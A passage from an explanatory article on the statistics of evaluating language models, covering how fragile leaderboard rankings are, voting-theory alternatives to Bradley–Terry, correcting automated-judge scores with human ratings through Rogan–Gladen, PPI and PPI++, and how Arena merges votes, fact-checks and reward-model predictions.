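| Chatbot Arena, judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| MT-Bench, judge model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the first case, two versions of GPT-4 swapped places. In the two votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote's pull on a rating equals the gap between the result and the prediction. A loss to which the rating model gave a 5% chance has a pull of 0.95, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

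The result is less alarming than it sounds, because two nearly tied models can swap places after almost any small change, and the swap doesn't mislead a reader who treats them as tied. Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, and the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. But confidence intervals do not remove the problem entirely. When the researchers ranked models by their intervals, dropping 29 votes, or 0.05%, still changed which models shared first place.

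Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is steadier because it uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. MT-Bench compares only six models, so the gaps between them may matter as much. Their test is most useful as a warning against announcing a new leader on a narrow margin, and it runs on a laptop in minutes.

### Rules from voting theory

Suppose 60% of raters prefer model A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, but B beats C unanimously, so B's average win rate is 70%. If raters see every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks B first. Removing C puts A first, although no rater has changed their mind about A and B. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this dependence on the other models to Bradley–Terry's similarity to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option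 by how many others it beats on each ballot.

*Condorcet-consistent* rules always rank a system first if it beats every other system head to head, as A does here. Under *clone-consistent* rules, adding near-copies of a system does not change whether the winner comes from the group made up of that system and its copies. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) defines both properties and lists several rules that have them. Such rules suit the question "which system would most people choose over any alternative?"

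Condorcet-consistent rules are not better for every purpose. In this example, 40% of raters rank A last and none rank B last, so B may be the safer default for a product that everyone must share. These rules also need a way to break cycles.

Other researchers want the top of a leaderboard to represent different groups of users. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from *a* (best) to *f* (worst), and 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, opinions are more mixed, but every pair of models has the same win rate as in the first. Bradley–Terry therefore gives both populations the same ranking, with *a*, *b* and *c* at the top. Those three include the favourite of every user in the second population, but they are the three models that 40% of the first population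 like least.

To avoid this, Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a standard called *local stability*. For any top *k*, no more than 1/*k* of users should prefer the same excluded model to all *k* models on the list. The top three fail in the first population because 40% of users prefer *f* to all of them, above the 33% limit. Their method builds the list in rounds, each time adding models for users whom earlier choices served badly.

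Haghtalab and colleagues tested this on simulated users, with tastes based on Arena's votes in 20 prompt categories. When users within a category had similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five failed to meet the standard, while the new method met it at every list length. When users' tastes varied widely, both methods met it. Most of the support for the new method comes from this simulation, because the mathematical guarantee is loose. Under the guarantee, roughly 16/*k* of users could still be dissatisfied with a list of *k* models, so it guarantees nothing for a top ten. The method also needs several votes from each person, on pairs chosen as they vote, so it cannot run on existing Arena data.

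### One ranking or several

A simpler way to represent different users is to publish a ranking for each group. Moondra and colleagues fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings to Arena votes by language, language family and task, using 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models. Each of the overall top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average across language families, and Grok 4 came last in one family. They conclude that the global ranking is largely misleading, and that the apparent noise comes from mixing groups with consistent but conflicting preferences.

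The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Moondra and colleagues report that most decisive votes "cancel out", meaning that another vote on the same pair of models went the other way. But votes would also cancel if everyone had identical tastes and each model's replies varied in quality. If model A won 60% of the votes for that reason, the 40% for model B would cancel an equal number for A, so 80% of the votes would cancel.

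They also fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes. Each vote compares two of the 52 models, so in a group that small each model appears in about two votes, and a model that wins both will look almost unbeatable. Language groups had wider gaps between models than random groups, which suggests that language matters, but only if the random groups were equally small.

Moondra and colleagues report that five rankings "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five confidently predicted its winner. By that standard, two opposite rankings with large gaps between models would together cover every decisive vote, so the figure is weak evidence that users fall into five groups. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate disagreement between users from noise without knowing who cast each vote.

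They are more convincing when they point out how little the order means at the top. In May 2026, only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena's website. They say this gives the first model a 53% chance of beating the fiftieth, but on the scale they define, the chance is 57%.

A single overall score for each system uses all the votes, so its intervals are narrower than those of any one group's scores. Someone who must choose one system for a mixed set of users also needs an overall answer. Publishing dozens of separate rankings makes it more likely that some company can advertise a first place that arose by luck. But a single score can hide a cycle in the preferences, a large dissatisfied minority, or the fact that the leader depends on who happened to vote.

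The best compromise is to publish one overall ranking with its weights, each system's possible ranks, and the head-to-head win rates. Separate rankings are worth adding for groups the evaluators named in advance, if each group has enough votes to show that its ranking differs from the overall one by more than chance would produce.

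## How can a few human ratings correct many automated scores?

To correct a judge model's scores, an evaluator measures the model's errors on a random subset that humans have labelled. One method uses how often the model makes each kind of mistake to correct the scores. Another subtracts the model's average error.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers are acceptable. A judge model passes 80% of 10,000 answers that nobody has rated. The evaluator draws another 400 answers at random, and both people and the judge rate them:

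| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 268 | 12 | 280 |
| People fail | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Total | 316 | 84 | 400 |

The 400 human ratings alone give a success rate of 70%, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The judge's estimate of 80% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, but the judge is too lenient. It passed 79% of the same 400 answers, while people passed 70%.

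### Rogan–Gladen: working back from the judge's error rates

Rogan and Gladen published their correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In AI evaluation, the automated judge takes the place of the screening test.

The first step is to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the human-labelled subset. The judge passed 268 of the 280 good answers, a sensitivity of 95.7%, and failed 72 of the 120 bad ones, a specificity of 60%. Youden's J is therefore 0.957 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.557.

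The second step is to take the earlier formula for the share of answers a judge passes, p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, and solve it for the true success rate θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

The corrected success rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.557 = 71.8%.

Dividing by J also magnifies random error, by a factor of 1.8 in this case and by 10 if J is 0.1. The error rates are themselves estimates, and the specificity rests on only 120 answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the resulting variance. With *n* answers that only the judge has scored and *m* that people have rated too, it is

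(1/J²) × [p(1 − p)/n + (θ × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − θ) × specificity × (1 − specificity))/m]

In the example, this gives a standard error of 2.9 points. The evaluator would have done better to ignore the judge and report the 400 human ratings.

### PPI: subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which appeared in the journal *Science* in 2023, skips the error rates. It takes the judge's average on the unlabelled answers and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones:

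PPI estimate = judge's average on unlabelled answers − average of (judge's score − human rating) on labelled answers

The judge passed 48 answers that people failed and failed 12 that people passed, so it overstated the success rate by (48 − 12)/400, or nine percentage points. The PPI estimate is 80% − 9% = 71%. The same subtraction works for scores from 1 to 5, which have no single sensitivity or specificity.

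The variance has one part for each sample:

p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the judge's errors)/m

The judge's error is +1 on 48 answers, −1 on 12 and 0 on the other 340, which gives a variance of 0.142. The standard error is therefore the square root of 0.16/10,000 + 0.142/400, or 1.9 points. PPI is more precise here than the human ratings alone because the judge's errors vary less than the ratings, which have a variance of 0.21. If a judge makes many mistakes in both directions, its errors can vary more than the ratings, and plain PPI is then less precise than the human ratings alone.

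### PPI++: deciding how much weight to give the judge

The tuned version, PPI++, removes that danger. It starts from the human ratings and adjusts them by a fraction of the difference between the judge's two averages:

PPI++ estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

In the example, this is 70% + λ × (80% − 79%). The judge passed one percentage point more of the unlabelled answers than of the labelled ones. The unlabelled answers may have been slightly better, or the judge may have made more lenient mistakes on them. The weight λ sets how much of this difference to add to the 70%. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Rogan–Gladen is equivalent to a weight of 1/J, or 1.79, so it increases the one-point difference to 1.8 points.

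The weight that gives the smallest variance is

λ = n/(n + m) × (covariance of the judge's scores and human ratings) / (variance of the judge's scores)

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the covariance divided by the variance is the human pass rate among answers the judge passed minus the rate among those it failed. People passed 84.8% of the first group (268 of 316) and 14.3% of the second (12 of 84), so each extra pass from the judge predicts 0.848 − 0.143 = 0.705 more good answers. Multiplying 0.705 by 10,000/10,400 gives a weight of 0.68. With that weight, the estimate is 70.7% and its standard error is 1.8 points.

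The evaluator could get the same 70.7% by counting every pass from the judge as 0.848 of a good answer and every fail as 0.143, then averaging over all 10,400 answers. Chen and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail ratings in large samples, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance than this one.

PPI++ also protects against a useless judge. If the judge's scores are unrelated to people's ratings, the best weight for those scores is zero, and only the human ratings count. Plain PPI lacks this protection, and it improves on using just the human ratings only if the best weight is above one half.

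### How many ratings the judge is worth

The *effective sample size* is the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without a judge:

effective sample size = m × (variance with human ratings alone) / (variance of the combined estimate)

| Method | Weight on the judge | Estimate | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 0 | 70.0% | 2.3 points | 400 |
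| Rogan–Gladen | 1.79 | 71.8% | 2.9 points | about 240 |
| PPI | 1 | 71.0% | 1.9 points | about 570 |
| PPI++ | 0.68 | 70.7% | 1.8 points | about 640 |

An evaluator can predict the gain before collecting any ratings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula for PPI++:

effective sample size = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings, and *N* is the total number of items the judge has scored, including the labelled ones. In the example ρ² is 0.39, so the formula gives 400 / (1 − 0.39 × 0.96), which is again about 640.

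By the same formula, improving the judge would help more here than running it on more answers. Running it on a million more answers would raise the effective sample size only to about 660, while a better judge, with ρ² at 0.6, would raise it to about 945 with the same 10,000 verdicts.

### How the estimators compared in 2026

Chen and colleagues tested the methods in simulations with 2,000 answers, of which people had rated 1% to 10%. With a weak judge, whose sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen's confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than plain PPI's.

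They then used real votes from Arena on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They kept a random 10% of the votes as the human-labelled subset and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same replies. Across 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals were:

| Method | Width of interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 points |
| PPI | 35–44 points |
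| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals were nearly useless because they were so wide relative to the 0–100% range of possible win rates. Intervals from uncorrected judge verdicts were even worse, and for three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, they never contained the true win rate.

The comparison overstates the benefit of PPI++. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each subset would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points on their own, so the judges seem not to have reduced the number of human votes needed. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their scores could add little information.

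Some researchers accept a small bias to reduce random error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the success rate and the judge's error rates together, but limit each error rate to a plausible range calculated from the human-labelled subset. In the worked example, the judge passed 48 of the 120 answers that people failed, or 40%, so the method would keep that error rate between about 35% and 45%. These limits prevent the method from estimating implausible error rates when human ratings are scarce.

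On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++, about the same improvement as having 10% more human ratings. Fitting the model separately for answers on which the judge was more and less confident made the error up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few human ratings. Shen and colleagues' analysis of a simpler version, with the judge's error rates fixed at slightly wrong values, shows that the bias stays the same as ratings accumulate while the random error shrinks, which is why the unbiased methods eventually become more accurate.

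Explicit error rates also help test whether a system meets a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on actual failures into a limit on the failures a judge reports. Suppose a buyer requires that fewer than 35% of answers fail. The judge in the example fails 60% of bad answers and 4.3% of good ones, so if exactly 35% of answers were bad, it would fail 0.60 × 35% + 0.043 × 65% = 23.8% of all answers. Subtracting about three points to allow for random error lowers the threshold to 20.8%. The judge failed 20% of answers, so the system passes.

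About three-quarters of the variance behind that allowance comes from estimating how often the judge catches a bad answer, because people found only 120 bad answers to test it on. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test is less likely than PPI to certify a system that deserves it. They accept this because their test lets an evaluator see which of the judge's error rates is the problem and choose another judge.

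### What real judges save

In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) present GLIDE, an open-source library that implements PPI++ and its variants. They tested it on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations that experts had labelled according to whether an AI assistant's behaviour was a security risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, labelled 65.5% of the conversations risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts. The correlation between its labels and theirs was 0.59.

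Merad and colleagues estimated the risk rate 1,000 times, each time keeping a different random subset of 100 expert labels and hiding the rest. PPI++ and its variants made the 90% intervals 16–20% narrower than the expert labels alone did, as narrow as 143 to 157 expert labels alone would give. Sampling and correcting separately within each of the five domains, such as finance and programming, worked best. Sending the experts the conversations that the judge was least sure about worked nearly as well. The judge's verdicts alone gave narrower intervals, but these were centred 13 points too high.

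Arawjo, who built a similar tool called evalstats, used simulations to find out how good a judge must be. With ρ² at 0.4, the judge increased the effective number of human ratings by 57% on average and by at least 36%. With ρ² at 0.2, the smallest increase was 6%. Arawjo therefore recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the judge below 0.2. For pass-or-fail ratings, those thresholds correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The judge in the worked example, with ρ² at 0.39 and a kappa of 0.61, is close to Arawjo's recommended minimum.

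Many preference ratings cannot reach that level, however good the judge. If a single rater's reliability is 0.24, as Broukhim and colleagues found for written replies, even a judge that predicts the average rater perfectly will have a ρ² of only 0.24 with individual ratings, and will save at most 24% of them. The remaining variation is disagreement between raters, which no judge can predict. Averaging several ratings per item raises this limit, but the extra ratings offset the saving. PPI should therefore save more ratings on questions with a fairly clear answer than on matters of taste.

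Another limit applies to the newest systems. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it is judging, no correction can save more than about half of the human labels. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is also right 90% of the time. At best, out of every hundred answers, the judge rejects all ten wrong ones and ten correct ones. Its ρ² is then 0.44, so it saves at most 44% of the labels. As the system and judge both become more accurate, this maximum approaches 50%.

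The limit matters most at the frontier, where no stronger model is available as a judge. It doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering, for instance when the judge has a reference answer or can run the code. It also doesn't apply in the worked example, because the judge agrees with people on 85% of answers while the system succeeds on about 70%.

### Why close agreement does not make correction unnecessary

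Researchers often check that an automated judge agrees well with people and then run ordinary significance tests on its raw scores. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, using judges with various biases. For ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For pass-or-fail ratings, higher agreement, measured by kappa, reduced the risk, but in one case a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still had a false-positive rate of about 37%.

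An automated judge with little random noise and a small bias towards one system will agree closely with people. But because there is so little noise, even that small bias is enough to produce a statistically significant difference between systems.

Arawjo also constructed an example in which bias hides a real improvement. A student tests whether new style instructions improve an AI coach's written feedback. An automated judge scores the feedback from 60 practice sessions on a 25-point scale and finds the new version 0.08 points worse, which is no real difference. But the judge favors longer feedback, and the new instructions make it shorter. The student can correct for this bias without knowing its cause, by rating both versions of the feedback for a random 15 sessions. The student's ratings agree closely with the judge's, at 0.83, but the corrected estimate puts the new version 1.43 points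 ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

### Comparing two systems

To compare two systems, an evaluator can apply PPI to the difference between their scores on the same request. In their 2026 study of machine translation, Gao and colleagues show that, with plenty of unlabelled items, the share of human ratings a metric saves is roughly

(correlation between human score differences and metric score differences)²

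The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio is this value averaged over all pairs of systems. A ratio of 0.4 means that using the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by about 40%.

An evaluator who ranks systems by a metric alone needs one that doesn't favour any of them. With PPI, a metric that always gives one system ten points too many does no harm, because the correction uses the human-labelled subset to find and remove the extra points. The metric only has to track, item by item, where one system did better than the other. Even a metric that tends to move in the opposite direction from human ratings can save labels, because the weight λ can be negative. The saving ratio therefore ranked metrics quite differently from the usual measures of agreement on whole systems.

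Gao and colleagues tested the method on six translation datasets with 20 to 200 human-labelled items and 800 unlabelled ones. MetricX, a trained metric, narrowed the confidence intervals much more than BLEU did. When they used a language-model metric called GEMBA without correction, its 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

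Both systems should translate the same texts. Using different texts for each system increased the variance of the corrected comparison by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

### Ranking many systems with chosen pairs

Leaderboards do not choose the pairs that voters see at random. A site may favour close matches, as Arena does, and may also show weak models less often to keep users happy. This complicates the use of ordinary PPI, which assumes that earlier votes do not influence which comparisons people judge next.

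Sargent and colleagues propose PP-Rank for this case. A judge model predicts how people would vote on every pair of models across a large set of prompts that nobody has voted on. Real votes then correct the predictions, using the same kind of weighting that Arena uses to account for how often it shows each pair. PP-Rank weights the judge's predictions separately for each pair, since they may be accurate for some pairs and inaccurate for others.

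A good judge helps most with rarely shown pairs. If the site shows a pair 2% of the time, each vote on it counts 50 times, so one surprising vote can move the ranking a lot. With the judge at full weight, only the gap between the vote and the judge's prediction counts 50 times. If the judge gave a 90% chance of a vote for model A and the voter chose A, that gap is 0.1.

The gain in precision lets a site show fewer expensive or unpopular pairs. In tests on synthetic data, PP-Rank cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. But the site still needs some random sampling. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of showing a pair shrinks towards zero, the estimate of that pair's win rate loses the usual gain in precision from running the site for longer, even with a judge model. Only a judge that correctly predicted every vote could remove the need for people, and human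 votes are too inconsistent to predict that well.

### Small samples

All these formulas rely on large-sample approximations. If the worked example had 40 human ratings instead of 400, the judge's specificity would be estimated from about 12 bad answers. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 human ratings, or 50 in each group if the evaluator corrects groups separately. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system, and evalstats does not report corrected results below 15.

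They also disagree about small samples. GLIDE offers bootstrap intervals when there are fewer than 50 ratings. Arawjo found ordinary bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly every setting with fewer than 100 items, and warns against them. That result doesn't refute GLIDE's version, which is a different method designed for PPI. But Merad and colleagues' published test of its coverage used 500 human ratings, so it doesn't show how the method performs with fewer than 50. An evaluator with 20 or 30 ratings should treat any corrected interval as approximate.

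Significance tests have the same weakness. With small labelled samples, the standard PPI test too often reported differences that did not exist in Gao and colleagues' simulations with occasional extreme scores. They offer a permutation test, which estimates how often a difference at least as large would appear if the signs of the item-by-item differences were random. This test is more reliable in small samples but misses more real differences, and it assumes that the item-by-item differences are spread symmetrically around their average.

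Perfect agreement in a small sample can also mislead. If a judge matches people on all 30 labelled items, PPI treats it as perfect and gives an interval that is far too narrow. A judge that is wrong on 9% of items would still match people on all 30 about 6% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items for each system, with one judge error in each direction, and disclosing them.

Repeatedly checking a live system makes a false alarm more likely. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one. GLIDE includes a monitor with wider limits, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level, however often the evaluator checks.

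### A subset that is not random

PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled items as on the rest, apart from chance differences. This holds if the labelled items are chosen at random, but it may not if they are chosen for convenience. Suppose raters choose the shortest answers because they are quick to check, and the judge overstates the success rate by three points on short answers but by nine points overall. The evaluator would subtract three points from the judge's 80% and report 77% instead of 71%. Rating more short answers would make the estimate look more certain without correcting this error.

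An evaluator can choose some items for human rating more often than others if they know each item's chance of being chosen and weight the ratings accordingly. This lets GLIDE send raters more of the doubtful items and still give a valid estimate. The ratings can't reveal scoring errors on items that had no chance of being chosen.

Merad and colleagues report that the assumption fails most often because evaluators collected the human ratings before the outputs whose scores they want to correct. If users' questions or the system have changed since then, the judge's average error may have changed too.

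Reusing the ratings to improve the judge also breaks the assumption. If an evaluator reads the judge's mistakes on the 400 answers and rewrites the judge's prompt to fix them, the judge will make mistakes less often on those answers than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends using a separate set of ratings to develop the judge, even for informal adjustments.

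### Judge errors that differ between systems

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which depend on the system being judged as well as on the judge. Evaluators who compare many systems would like to measure these rates once and reuse them, but rates measured on one system's answers can give the wrong correction for another's.

Suppose a second chatbot also succeeds 70% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge passes 60% of them instead of 40%. The judge will pass 85% of its answers overall. Correcting that figure with the first chatbot's error rates gives (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.557 = 80.8%. Although the two chatbots succeed equally often, the second leads by about six points in the raw verdicts and by nearly 11 after the correction.

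The same thing happened in Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimated differences in accuracy (Gemma minus Qwen), in percentage points, were:

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both systems | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
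| PPI++, separate human labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind when it was ahead, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19 that would have made readers confident in the wrong winner. Using separate error rates removed that false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, and the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, just missed the true value. Because the judge was so weak, PPI++ relied mainly on the human labels, so the miss may be due to chance in which questions were labelled.

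A check for differing error rates doesn't catch every case. In maths, the difference in J between the two systems was not statistically significant, but the shared correction still produced a clear lead for the wrong system. It is safer to collect human ratings on every system's outputs and use PPI++. Each new system then needs its own ratings, so the savings in human rating don't build up as an evaluator might hope.

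### Errors in the human ratings

All of these methods treat the human rating as the truth. The corrected figure estimates what the same raters would have said about all the answers, and it includes any bias they share.

Suppose 30 of the 280 answers that people passed contain false claims that the raters missed. The true success rate is then 250/400, or 62.5%. PPI++ still gives 70.7%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 74%, which excludes the true rate. More judge verdicts or more ratings from the same pool would narrow the interval slightly around the wrong number.

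A better automated judge wouldn't help either. If it caught all 30 false claims, those fails would count as errors against the human labels, and the correction would add them back to the success rate. This is a practical risk because crowdworkers do miss factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues showed. Likewise, correcting the same judge towards each of the two panels that rated the SummEval summaries could give two different results, each with a reasonable-looking confidence interval.

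Merad and colleagues list disagreement between raters as future work for GLIDE, and Gao and colleagues leave it out of their model. If each item has one rating from a randomly chosen rater, disagreement adds noise that the formulas already account for. But if a handful of people rate all 400 answers, one harsh rater shifts the whole correction, and the usual interval doesn't reflect this.

Because the labelled subset is small, an evaluator can spend more on each rating to improve its quality. In the worked example, 400 human ratings combined with the judge's scores give the same precision as 640 ordinary ratings alone. At five dollars each, the 640 ratings would cost $3,200, which is enough to pay eight dollars for each of the 400. If the extra three dollars gives raters time to check facts, it reduces a bias that more automated scoring cannot remove.

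## How are human votes and automated checks merged into one score?

Correcting a metric with human ratings makes sense only if the human rating is the right answer. Sometimes the two measure different things that both matter. For example, a vote records which reply a person liked, while a fact-check measures which reply was more accurate. An evaluator who cares about both can use a *composite score*, one number that combines several signals with stated weights. In June and July 2026, Arena launched three systems that combine human and automated evidence in different ways.

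### Votes and facts in one rating

The factuality ranking, launched on 14 July, covers Arena's text and search leaderboards, but visitors have to switch it on. It uses a random sample of *battles*, Arena's word for its pairwise comparisons. Arena describes the procedure as follows:

1. Software splits each reply into separate claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. A statement of the US president's age qualifies, but an opinion about the president's performance doesn't.
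2. Search agents look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims it has already verified.
3. Arena averages the probabilities for each reply, which gives *t_A* and *t_B*.
4. A formula turns the gap between the averages into a result between 0 and 1:

result for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_A − t_B) / τ))

The *temperature* τ controls how strongly a gap between the two replies' average scores affects the result. If A's claims average 0.75, B's average 0.95 and τ is 0.1, A's result is 0.12, close to an outright loss. With five claims per reply, one extra false claim is enough to produce a gap that large.

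Some replies contain nothing to check. In the text leaderboard's audited battles, at least one reply made a checkable claim 76% of the time, and Arena handles the cases differently:

| Replies with checkable claims | Factual result |
|---|---|
| Both | The formula above |
| One, and its claims are true overall | A tie |
| One, and its claims are false overall | A loss for the reply that made them |
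| Neither | None; only the human vote counts |

A model that never makes a checkable claim can therefore never lose on factuality. If its opponents' claims are false overall in 10% of battles, it will win those, tie the other 90%, and average 0.55, which is better than a typical model that makes checkable claims. Arena relies on the human votes to penalize this evasiveness, and they carry enough weight to do so. If users prefer the model only 20% of the time, its high factuality score, weighted at 25%, won't make up for that.

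The tie rule is also rather lenient. If "true overall" means an average probability above 50%, a reply with 40% false claims ties with one with no false claims.

### Fitting one rating to both signals

Arena fits a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes and the factual results. It chooses the ratings that minimise

(1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts + a small penalty on extreme ratings

where *w* is the factuality weight. Both losses have the same form. If the ratings predict that A beats B with probability *p*, and the actual result for A is *y*, the loss for that battle is

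−[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

For votes, *y* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For facts, *y* is the result of the procedure above, which can be any value between 0 and 1. The loss function is smallest when the predicted probability equals the average result.

Suppose A wins 60% of human votes against B but averages only 0.35 on factuality. Assume there are no other systems, the penalty is negligible, and each loss is an average over its own battles. The best-fitting probability is then simply the weighted average of the two results:

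p = (1 − w) × 0.60 + w × 0.35

The chess-style rating scale turns this into a lead in points:

| Factuality weight | Fitted chance that A beats B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 70 points |
| 25% | 53.8% | 26 points |
| 40% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 47.5% | −17 points |
| 100% | 35.0% | −108 points |

A leads at Arena's default weight and loses the lead above 40%.

It matters that the losses are averages. If they were sums instead, with 10,000 votes but only 1,000 audited battles, a nominal weight of 25% on the fact-checks would act like about 3%, and A would lead by 65 points. An evaluator who publishes a weight therefore also has to say how the losses are scaled.

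The temperature also affects how much the factual results count, though less visibly than the weight does. Arena sets it so that factual results vary as much as human votes do. If 30% of votes are ties, a typical factual result must lie about 0.42 away from a tie (0.5), near 0.08 or 0.92, so an ordinary difference in accuracy counts as almost a full win or loss. A higher temperature would pull the results towards 0.5. If it moved A's average from 0.35 to 0.42, A's lead at the default weight would be 38 points instead of 26.

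### What a 25% weight does

Arena expects a 25% weight to keep inaccurate models from topping the leaderboard. This isn't guaranteed, since A does much worse on factuality in the worked example and still leads. With a factuality score of 0.35, a model needs 55% of the votes to stay level with its rival, so a model with 54%, which is a 28-point lead, would fall behind. Leads at the top of the leaderboard are usually much smaller than A's, so the weight is probably large enough to keep an inaccurate model from beating a close rival, but not if voters clearly prefer the inaccurate model.

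Models' popularity and accuracy scores have only a weak positive correlation, so the ranking changes considerably with the weight. As the weight rises, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gain or hold steady, while Claude and Gemini models lose or hold steady. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 drop sharply.

Arena also finds that most of the top models by human preference lose points as the weight increases. This is expected when two scores are only weakly related, because the leaders on one are usually closer to average on the other, and mixing in the other score pulls them down. It doesn't show that users reward falsehoods, since a weak *positive* correlation means that more popular models tend to be slightly more accurate.

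Fact-checking is also a narrower test of quality than most users apply. A reply with twenty claims, 90% of them true, scores lower on factuality than a reply with one true claim. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the company's checks as very pedantic and says people would prefer the shorter reply only when the stakes are extremely high. The averages also weight a wrong date in a footnote the same as a wrong drug dose.

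The published confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both the votes and the fact-checks. Arena warns that they tend to widen as the fact-checks are given more weight, when there are fewer fact-checks than votes. The intervals do not account for bias in the fact-checks, which could arise if the search agents consistently misjudge some kind of claim, such as claims about recent news.

### AutoEval: machine votes until people vote

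AutoEval, which followed on 30 July, deals with the wait for votes on a new system. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes and lets it stand in for them. To rate a new system, Arena:

1. samples real prompts and replies from its live comparisons;
2. has the new system answer the same prompts;
3. scores both replies and converts the difference into a probability that users would prefer the new system's reply;
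4. adds these machine votes to the human votes on all the other systems and fits the usual ranking.

The result is ready in less than an hour and is labeled "AutoEval" until enough people have voted. Arena reports that the reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than judge models such as GPT-5. This is plausible because the reward model was trained on votes from the same population, while a general judge model must infer their preferences from a prompt.

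With this kind of merging, human votes affect the new system's results only indirectly, by fixing the positions of its opponents. Every judgement of the new system itself comes from the reward model. PPI can't correct these scores, because it needs human ratings of the new system's own replies. If the reward model scores the system's style more highly than people would, the system's rating will stay too high until people start voting on its replies.

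Arena tested AutoEval by training the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026, then predicting the scores of models released later. The predictions had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the eventual human scores, and most fell well within those scores' confidence intervals.

A correlation that high sounds almost perfect, but it says little about close rivals. The most common measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is

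ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems. Take 40 systems and reverse the order within every group of four, so that 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 4, 3, 2, 1, and so on down the list. Every system now has the wrong rank, and the true leader is fourth. But ρ is still 0.981, because each system has moved by at most three places in a list of 40.

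Accuracy by score gap is more informative. Across more than 40 test models, Arena reports these results for picking the better of two:

| Gap in human scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Over 15 points | Correct every time |
| Over 10 points | Correct more than 90% of the time |
| Under 5 points | Human votes cannot separate the models either |

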